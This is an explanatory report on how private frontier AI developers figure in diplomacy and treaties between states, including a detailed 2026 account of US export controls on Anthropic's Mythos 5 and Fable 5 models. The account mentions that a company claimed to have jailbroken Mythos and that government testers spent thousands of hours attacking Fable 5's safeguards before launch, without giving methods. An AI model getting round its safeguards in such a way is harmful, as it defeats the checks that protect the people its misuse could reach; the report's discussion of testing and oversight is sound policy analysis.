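# Private AI companies in agreements and diplomacy between states

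## What are Track One and Track Two diplomacy, and why do AI companies matter to them?

Track One diplomacy consists of official talks between representatives who can commit their states. Track Two consists of unofficial talks among people outside government, who may know the officials well but cannot commit a state to anything. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a subject of both. Governments have opened a first binding treaty on AI for signature, and American and Chinese experts meet unofficially to discuss its safety and military uses. A few private companies, called frontier developers, train the AI models at or near the highest capability available, so when one government promises another something about those models, the promise usually concerns property that belongs to a company.

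### Who attends, and what they can commit to

In *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which the US Congress founded, classifies the tracks by who takes part. Track One talks are between governments, and Track Two talks have no government participants. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials meet outside experts but speak unofficially, which lets the officials go beyond their talking points. Neither Track 1.5 nor Track Two carries official weight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs Track 1.5 and Track Two talks, cites a China–US dialogue on nuclear issues as an example of Track 1.5. From 2004 to 2019, the dialogue brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers.

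The distinction between Track One and Track Two is not always clear in practice. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, counts some processes as Track Two even though they include officials "acting in their private capacity". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets clearer rules on who can commit a state to a treaty (English text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht*, 1969). Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Most other people need "full powers", a document in which the state names them as its representative. If someone without that authority claims to conclude a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards.

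Whether someone is taking part in Track One or Track Two depends on their mandate, whatever their job. USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* treats private citizens as official mediators when a government appoints them, and gives former president Jimmy Carter as an example. An AI company's chief executive who talks to a foreign minister over dinner can commit the company at most. An engineer from the same company who joins a national delegation is in a Track One meeting, but still cannot sign for the state without full powers.

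Unofficial talks were held before anyone called them Track Two diplomacy. In the early 1960s John Burton, a scholar and former senior Australian diplomat, began to convene people who were close to power but did not make the decisions themselves. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), he had them analyse the dispute together instead of bargaining, and he used this method on a border conflict between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the name. By his own account in Esalen's *Track II Diplomacy*, it first appeared in print in 1981–82, in a *Foreign Policy* article he wrote with the psychiatrist William D. Davidson. Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) quotes that article's description, "unofficial, non-structured interaction", and a fuller one from 1987. The 1987 description says that Track Two helps leaders by exploring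 possible solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining, and that it is "in no way a substitute" for official relations.

Officials have guarded that last point. Jones traces their suspicion of private diplomacy to the Logan Act of 1799, which Congress passed after a private citizen, Dr Logan, went to Paris to discuss US–French relations. Under the Act, an American who deals with a foreign government without authority, intending to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States, risks a fine or up to three years in prison. In the foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, a former senior US official recalls having the State Department tell foreign governments, more than once, that Washington was not involved in a Track Two initiative. The official later came to think that such talks, done properly, complement official ones.

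The standard example of successful Track Two diplomacy is the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. A Norwegian scholar began the contacts unofficially, and they became full Track One negotiations. More often, Track Two participants brief officials or write memos, and the officials decide whether to use their ideas. On AI, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes recurring Track Two dialogues in which American and Chinese experts work through sensitive scenarios in simulations and tabletop exercises.

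### From an idea to a binding rule

If governments take up an idea, their representatives negotiate a treaty text and adopt it, either by the consent of every state taking part or, at a large conference, normally by a two-thirds vote. Then they sign it. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signature does not yet make it binding, though a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a state needs the time between signature and ratification to win approval at home and pass the legislation that gives the treaty domestic effect. That legislation, called implementing law, can turn a duty between states into a duty on a company. The treaty enters into force when its own conditions are met, often a fixed number of ratifications,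 and only then does a consenting state become a party to it.

The next step is verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. The Vienna Convention has no procedure for this, so negotiators who want one have to write it into their treaty.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force after it is signed. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that it was still not in force two years later. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and only the EU, which is not a member state, had deposited one. The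 article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls this "expressive hard law" because the convention is a treaty in form but, for now, mainly signals what the signatories support.

A political declaration looks similar on paper, but states often choose the word "declaration" because they do not intend to create binding obligations. The title alone does not determine whether a document is binding, since the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A company pledge is a promise by a firm. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. A civil society tracker cited by ITU found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

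The consequences of breaking a promise such as "we will give notice before a very large training run" depend on who made it and in what kind of document. If a state breaks a promise it made in a treaty, the other parties have a legal claim against that state. If the promise was in a political declaration, they have a diplomatic grievance. If a company breaks its own pledge, a foreign government has no treaty claim against anyone, because no state made the promise.

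### Weapons that states owned, and models that they mostly do not

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for agreements about dangerous technology. The states at the table owned the weapons, so negotiators rarely had to discuss ownership. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. To comply, a government had to ask its own armed forces for the date and pass it on. Private contractors built many of the American missiles, but they built them for the government, which kept the finished missiles in its own silos and submarines. Industry did take part in some nuclear diplomacy. NTI lists industry stakeholders among the participants in its Track 1.5 dialogue, but that dialogue is about securing nuclear materials, not counting warheads.

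An AI agreement would be about models, training runs, computing clusters and test results. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, and it takes place on a computing cluster, a large group of specialised chips in one or more data centres. Test results are the evidence of what the model can do, and specialists are needed to interpret them. At the frontier, companies own most of these things and employ most of the specialists, although governments own some clusters and employ some specialists too. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025–26 research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues describe companies as holding essential technical expertise and controlling model development. The experts they surveyed nevertheless rated companies lowest of all the actors on the qualities they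 wanted in governance, largely because of profit motives and a lack of transparency and accountability.

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) concludes from a study of AI forums up to mid-2025 that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and implementing commitments, although the forums admit many kinds of participant. He seems right about who decides on a text. However, the commitments he describes are soft law, statements of principle that a government can largely carry out by adopting policies. Carrying out a rule about a particular training run takes more than that, and is harder than agreeing on the text.

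### What a state may lack

It helps to split "the companies have it and the government does not" into four separate shortages.

- Legal authority is the power to order a company to report, to wait, to stop or to admit an inspector. A government may know all about a run and have no statute under which to delay it.
- Information is knowledge of what exists and what the company plans. A government with wide powers to demand documents still has to know that there is something to ask about.
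- Technical skill is the ability to judge the answer. A ministry can receive a complete set of training logs and have nobody who can tell whether they are complete.
- Physical possession is control of the chips, the building or the model file. Without it the state depends on somebody else to carry out its order.

A state can have one of these without the others, and each gap has a different remedy. A new law supplies authority but no engineers. A government institute that tests a model at the developer's invitation may have skill and information but no authority. Requisitioning a data centre would give the state possession of the chips, but the staff who run it could resign, and a model, unlike a missile, can be in several places at once, so copies might be elsewhere. Respondents to a survey by Ebner and colleagues named legal authority and technical knowledge among the main gaps in preparing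 for AI risks, along with political priority and aligned interests. The survey measures opinion, not what any particular government can do.

For nuclear weapons the owning state had all four, or could get them from contractors who answered to it.

### One rule, followed through

Take an imaginary treaty between State A and State B. Each must notify the other 30 days before anyone on its territory starts a training run of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The size of a run is roughly

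$C = N \times r \times u \times t$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the peak number of operations per second for each chip, $u$ is the fraction of that peak that the run achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Say a developer in State A plans to use 300,000 chips at a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, with 40% utilisation, for 60 days. The total is about 1.24 × 10²⁷, so State A owes a notice. If the plan is for 45 days, the total is about 9.3 × 10²⁶ and State A owes nothing. The same is true if the run lasts 60 days but utilisation is only 30%.

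This means that the duty turns on a plan. Before the run starts there is nothing to observe except a company's intentions, and satellite pictures of a large data centre do not show how long the next job will last, or whether the chips will train one model or serve customers. From drafting to enforcement, State A needs the company at these points:

| Point in the process | What the company must do | What State A lacks without it |
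|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Explain how it counts operations, and which computation belongs to a single run | Technical skill |
| Learning of the run | Disclose the planned size and start date more than 30 days ahead | Information |
| Waiting out the notice period | Hold off the start, whatever the delay costs | Legal authority, physical possession |
| Keeping the notice accurate | Report if the run grows, restarts or moves to another cluster | Information |
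| Answering State B's questions | Release records and let staff explain them | Information, technical skill |
| Stopping a run that breaks the rule | Halt the job and secure the saved copies of the model | Legal authority, physical possession |

Two companies are often involved, because a developer may rent its chips from a cloud provider. The developer knows what the run is for, and the provider controls the machines. The rule as drafted covers only runs on a party's own territory, so it would not cover a run on chips rented in a third country.

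State A can pass the law and send the notice on its own, but almost everything the notice reports happens inside a company. If the company doesn't disclose a run, State B cannot easily tell whether State A hid it or never knew about it. That distinction may not help State A much legally. Under the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so State A could not excuse the missing notice by saying that no statute allowed it to ask the company.

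## How far do governments control what AI companies can build and release?

In the notification example, State A needed a company to disclose a training run, wait and, if necessary, stop. Whether a real government could get a company to do these things depends on its legal powers. In 2026 the United States tried several of its powers on the AI developer Anthropic. It cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models within hours. According to one official, it had earlier asked Anthropic to hold the models back, but Anthropic released them anyway. Nothing the government did in the dispute limited what Anthropic could build.

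### Who could use Mythos, April to September 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic first showed Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and combining them into attacks. In tests it found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Such a model can help defenders find and patch flaws, but it can also help attackers find them first, so Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, under an arrangement it named Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a coalition of more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, and allowed them to use it only for defence.

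Anthropic could choose who used Mythos because it owned the model and the United States did not require licences for new models. The first partners in Glasswing, its access programme, were mostly American companies, banks and government agencies, although heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could also try the model. Cameron Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* hearing foreign diplomats' frustration at Glasswing's American focus.

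The European Union had no access to Mythos by early May, although the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, had talked to Anthropic. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission could only ask for access until 2 August, when its enforcement powers over the most advanced models would start. Its spokesperson said it would then ensure access to Mythos "if needed". Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was calmer about the delay and told the Parliament that companies were already patching their systems successfully with less sophisticated models.

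The Commission had another possible supplier. In May OpenAI offered it access to a new model that could find software vulnerabilities. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI. He said the company had also begun contacting member states. A government that one developer turns away can therefore try a competitor, if the competitor has a comparable model and is willing to share it. This alternative helped the Commission's bargaining position but gave it no right to access any model.

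Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to meet Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) gave 28 May as the planned date, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing.

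Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, though some headlines, including Techzine's, announced that the agency had already gained it. An ENISA source said that access was not yet confirmed, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, and the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. One open question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online, which cites the *Financial Times*. This is awkward for a security agency, because using a foreign company's model to look for its own weak points could reveal them to that company.

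The US government then intervened. By June the current version of the model was Mythos 5, and Anthropic had also released Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber uses. In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said another company then claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way round the safeguards.

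On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive based on national security powers. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, so Anthropic would need a licence to supply them abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable the models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. It probably could not tell which of its users were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

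Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said that the letter contained no details of the security concern, that the jailbreak it had reviewed turned up only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down.

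Other states had no say in the directive, and the cutoff took only an evening. The Commission had spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic, but the US Commerce Department did not need to consult Brussels before stopping what the company had offered. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Governments could lobby Washington, as some did over a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit in Évian, or try to depend less on American models. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to develop their own AI, but such projects take years.

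On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) cites a Reuters source who put their number at more than 100. The administration did not say how it would vet them. In April, Anthropic had picked the customers itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", though he had no objection to extensive safety testing.

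Lutnick lifted the controls in another letter on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general release the next day, but Anthropic was still coordinating wider access to Mythos with the government, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes. Also on 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

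ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that day that the agency had the model and was testing it, but the spokesperson did not say which day access began. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) also reported the confirmation, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's newest model. The access did not include Mythos 5.1, the latest version, which the British institute did not get either, according to Bloomberg's source.

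By then the Commission had held its AI Act powers for more than five weeks. Its spokesperson credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the result and did not mention a legal demand, though the prospect of one may have helped. The Commission has leverage because developers must comply to operate in the European market. That leverage is probably weaker over a model that the developer has not put on general sale.

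### Why Washington could stop exports but not a release

US export-control law covers transfers to foreigners, and the Commerce Department could apply it to a named company by letter. The administration had no equivalent procedure for ordering a developer to wait before serving Americans, so it asked Anthropic to wait, and by the official's account Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It objected that the June directive did not follow such a process.

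It also helped the government that customers used the models as an online service. Anthropic could end everyone's access itself, so the government did not have to seize computers or find copies. Of the four things that a state may lack, the government had legal authority over foreign access, some information from tests before the launch and a company that obeyed. It lacked physical possession, but did not need it because Anthropic complied.

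A government in this position could promise another state that it would keep a named model away from foreigners, and fulfil that promise the same night. It could not safely promise that its companies would wait 30 days before any release, because that would depend on their consent. The export power might cause a delay indirectly, as it did in June, when a ban on foreign users also shut out Americans. But that happened only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. A developer that checked its users' nationality could comply with the same letter and keep serving Americans.

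Export controls can also undermine the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the cutoff had made that strategy irrelevant. A tech industry source in the same report expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to systems that Washington can switch off. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and national security. Others in the industry thought the cutoff might be a one-off. That is possible, but the government was reportedly also behind OpenAI's decision in the same month to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models.

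### Voluntary testing before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a way for the government to see powerful models early, in these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses it and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
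3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

A developer can decline at any point. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so other dangers, such as an ability to help design a pathogen, would not qualify a model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, and officials had considered making government approval compulsory. Axios credits David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, with keeping a licensing regime out of the order. He thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulator.

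Under section 3(c) of the order, the section cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence for new models. But this does not limit powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them to require a licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system that followed "de facto" licensing.

The detailed framework under the order is secret. The administration had finished it by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner wrote. Conner asks, among other things, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to allies because, if Anthropic declined to give the British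 institute its latest model, the British government would want to know whether to raise the matter with the company or the White House.

The order added to existing testing agreements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had a partnership with Anthropic to test models before deployment. Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch it worked with the US government, the British institute and others, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Early testing gave the government information, but the government still had no way to delay the launch. The testing also did not settle in advance how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify withdrawing a model, so Anthropic and the administration argued about that afterwards.

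The testing unit is also weak. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that politics will affect the unit's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The White House Accord, a set of commitments signed by companies, is voluntary too. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies that signed it.

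### The Pentagon as a customer

Before the Mythos dispute, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had tried to use its buying power to get a contract that allowed any lawful use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. The company refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and would not sign a contract on the department's terms.

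On 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that no US company had received before. The department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out the results:

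| Statute | Court and date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, under which the risk must come from an "adversary" | Federal district court in northern California, 27 August | For Anthropic: enforcing contract limits in good faith does not make a company an adversary |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September, by two votes to one | For the department: building restrictions into a model through training counts as manipulating it |

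The appeals judges held that the statute turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They did not accuse the company of bad faith. Since the department needed only one of its two grounds, the ban stands unless a further appeal succeeds. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the reasoning could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

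This lets the government punish a developer severely, but not force it to obey. Anthropic kept its restrictions, lost the department's business and continued selling to everyone else. The government still needed the company, whose engineers were reportedly helping the NSA, itself part of the department, to use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Another state would be wrong to assume that Washington can direct an American developer because the two work together on secret projects, or that Washington has lost all influence over the developer because they are in court.

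### China's controls before public release

In China, more of the control comes before a public launch. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, filing works much like licensing, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews chatbots before they open to the public. Officials may also inspect a service, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms.

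The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering such a service. A laboratory can therefore train a very large model and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures, a gap that matters for any treaty about training. Neither China's published rules nor the American order requires a company to get permission for a training run.

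The Chinese state has other ways to influence a developer. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. The state can also gain influence through a small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and now a large AI developer, and gained the right to name a director. None of this proves that officials approve each model. Having a Party committee inside a company does not by itself create a legal veto over releases, and informal instructions rarely become public.

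Still, it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly rebutting a security order the same day, or suing the defence ministry. Beijing could probably hold back a public launch more reliably than Washington could. But greater legal power does not necessarily mean that Beijing knows more about what its companies are training. A regulator that reviews chatbots mainly for political content may have few people who can judge a model's ability to attack software.

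### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

All these forms of control depend on somebody being able to withdraw the model, which nobody can do once the developer has published its weights (the model's parameters). Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model without an account, so the developer cannot revoke access or monitor use. Users can also train the model further, and may remove its safeguards in the process. A licence may forbid this, but to enforce it the developer would have to find the offender and sue.

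If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the letter of 12 June would have achieved very little. Anthropic could have shut down its own service and taken down the file, but it could not have recalled copies that people had already downloaded, and the US government could not have recalled those abroad. Governments would keep some influence over the hardware, since the largest models need many expensive chips and most users would rent them, but controlling hardware is much less precise than switching off a service.

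A state that wants to stop an open-weight model from spreading therefore has to act before publication. This applies to Chinese regulators as well as American ones. Beijing can pressure a developer before it publishes and block a service at home afterwards, but it cannot take a file back from users in Brazil or Germany. Keeping the weights private does not guarantee lasting control either. Chatham House argues that restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent it from spreading. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who compares the directive to the US attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which generally failed.

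Foreign governments may see an advantage in a model that nobody can withdraw. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's openly published models to American services. After June they had a stronger reason to, because a published model keeps working whatever its developer's government decides. This makes the model dependable for allies, but it also means that nobody can recall it from an attacker.

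### Are the companies acting like sovereigns?

Some commentators have begun to describe the largest technology companies as sovereigns. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer used the term "technopolar" for a world in which such companies rival states for influence. The Mythos case offers some support for this view. For two months Anthropic decided which institutions could use a tool that governments considered important to their security, and the European Commission sent officials to Anthropic's offices to ask for access. A former finance minister wrote to the Commission on OpenAI's behalf. Anthropic also refused terms that the US military wanted, and no government ordered it to accept them.

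Anthropic lacks the independence of a sovereign. It shut down its main product on a Friday night because a cabinet secretary had sent it a letter, even though it thought the directive was wrong. It then needed the government's permission to restore the product, and worked through a list of approved users, all of them American. The Pentagon excluded it from defence work, and a court upheld the exclusion. The company was free to act in April because no rule prevented it, and the government filled part of that gap in a day once it wanted to.

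The claim looks stronger from Brussels. For a state with no authority over Anthropic's home operations, the company's decision was often the one that mattered, at least until Washington made its own. The Commission could still wait for its AI Act powers, turn to OpenAI or threaten Anthropic's position in the European market. Countries with smaller markets have less to bargain with, and both the company and its home government can refuse them access. ENISA had Anthropic's offer at the start of June but still needed Washington to relax its controls before the agency could use the model.

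## Can a treaty between states bind a private AI developer?

A treaty usually cannot bind a company directly. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* makes a treaty in force "binding upon the parties to it", and the parties are states or international organisations. Even a state has no obligations under a treaty it hasn't joined unless it agrees to them, and a company normally cannot join. If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek could lawfully continue such runs until their governments imposed the ban on them.

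International law has a few exceptions, but they do little to bind AI developers. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. The Alien Tort Statute once allowed foreigners to sue companies in American courts for violating international law. According to Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the Supreme Court effectively ended such human rights cases in 2013 by applying to the statute the presumption that American laws do not reach conduct abroad.

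A treaty therefore normally affects a developer through a state, which either imposes a duty on the company or is responsible to other states for what the company does.

### Passing a law that applies to the company

States usually bind private companies to a treaty by passing a law that implements it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do this, and must also admit inspectors to private chemical plants. For the 30-day notification rule, the statute would have to specify what developers must report and to whom, forbid them to start before the 30 days have passed, and set a penalty large enough to deter a very rich company.

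State A's statute can cover anything the state has power to regulate, including training that never leads to a public product. But the company owes its duty only to State A, so State B cannot sue it under the treaty. If State A's regulator does nothing, State B can only take the matter up with State A. A later legislature may also repeal the statute while the treaty is still in force. The company would then no longer be bound by that duty, and State A would be in breach of the treaty.

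### Authorising and supervising private activity

In the 1960s, when governments dominated space activity, the Soviet Union wanted the Outer Space Treaty to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. They compromised on Article VI, under which private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". States also bear international responsibility for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. According to UNOOSA, the UN office for outer space affairs, states are also liable for damage caused by their space objects.

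This is stricter than an ordinary promise to legislate. A government that let a company launch without a licence would be in breach, even if the launch hurt nobody. An AI treaty with the same wording would require State A to license the activities it covered, such as large training runs or releases, and to keep supervising them afterwards. State A could not defend itself by arguing that the company had acted privately.

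The American government would currently have trouble accepting such a clause, because Executive Order 14409 keeps its testing scheme voluntary and disclaims any compulsory licence. The word "appropriate" would also be harder to apply to AI than to rockets, because a developer may have its headquarters in California, rent chips in the Gulf and serve customers from Ireland. The treaty would have to say which government supervises what. No government can continuously supervise an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies.

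### Due diligence

Even without a new treaty, customary international law requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. This duty, called due diligence, depends on the state's effort, so a government that regulates a danger sensibly may meet it even if harm follows. Ignoring a known danger may breach it.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the idea to companies in its advisory opinion on climate change. The court said a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction, in a passage quoted in a University of Auckland commentary. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains that the court also read the Paris Agreement as requiring diligence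 over private emitters. The Auckland commentary notes that the court otherwise gave private actors fairly little attention. Advisory opinions are not binding, though states and courts take them seriously.

The duty could plausibly extend to AI. If State A knew that a developer's model could shut down hospitals abroad, had the means to make the developer fix it and did nothing, an injured state would have a good argument that State A had breached it. The injured state would still have to prove the harm, the link to State A's inaction, and what a reasonable government would have done. On that last point, climate lawyers can cite decades of agreed science and treaty practice, but AI lawyers have much less. The duty also includes no requirement as specific as giving 30 days' notice. A treaty could help by listing the minimum steps, so that a state that skipped one could no longer argue about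 what was reasonable.

### When the company's conduct counts as the state's

The law sometimes treats a company's act as the state's own. The rules for this are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's expert body on international law. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

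Article 8 covers someone acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of," a state. The threshold for control is high. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan contra rebels, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because it had no proof that the United States controlled the particular operations. By that standard, Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract did not make everything Anthropic did an act of the United States. But if an intelligence agency told a company's engineers to break into a foreign network, the intrusion would be an act of the state.

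Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of the state if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The usual example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants acted on their own at first, but Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the court held that it had become an act of Iran. A president who declares that a company's cyberattack was national policy has probably adopted it in this sense, though praising a company's new model would fall far short.

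Attribution to the state covers little of what frontier developers normally do, because they decide to train and release models for commercial reasons, usually without government instructions. Attribution also makes the state responsible only after a wrong has occurred, and it places no duty on the company to report or wait.

### A contract with the treaty body

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a treaty organisation that would contract directly with companies that run high-capability APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses an AI model. The contracts would set basic standards, which the companies would also enforce against their users, and a company that broke them could lose its access keys. The proposal is based on ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names through private contracts. The satellite organisation Intelsat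 also paired a treaty with an operating agreement that telecoms companies could sign.

ICANN's contracts work because a domain it excludes stops functioning for most users. Nothing similar exists for APIs, since anyone can create one. Bayer accepts that states would have to create a similar bottleneck by law, by forbidding high-capability APIs outside the scheme, and she leaves enforcement to them. The contract could add detail and record a company's explicit agreement, but it would still depend on implementing law. It would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally or that people download and run themselves.

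### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors "acting on their behalf". For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

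The declarations that Overheid.nl reproduces show how much room this leaves:

| Party or signatory | What it declared about private actors |
|---|---|
| European Union | It will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act, to companies that market, provide or use AI systems in the EU |
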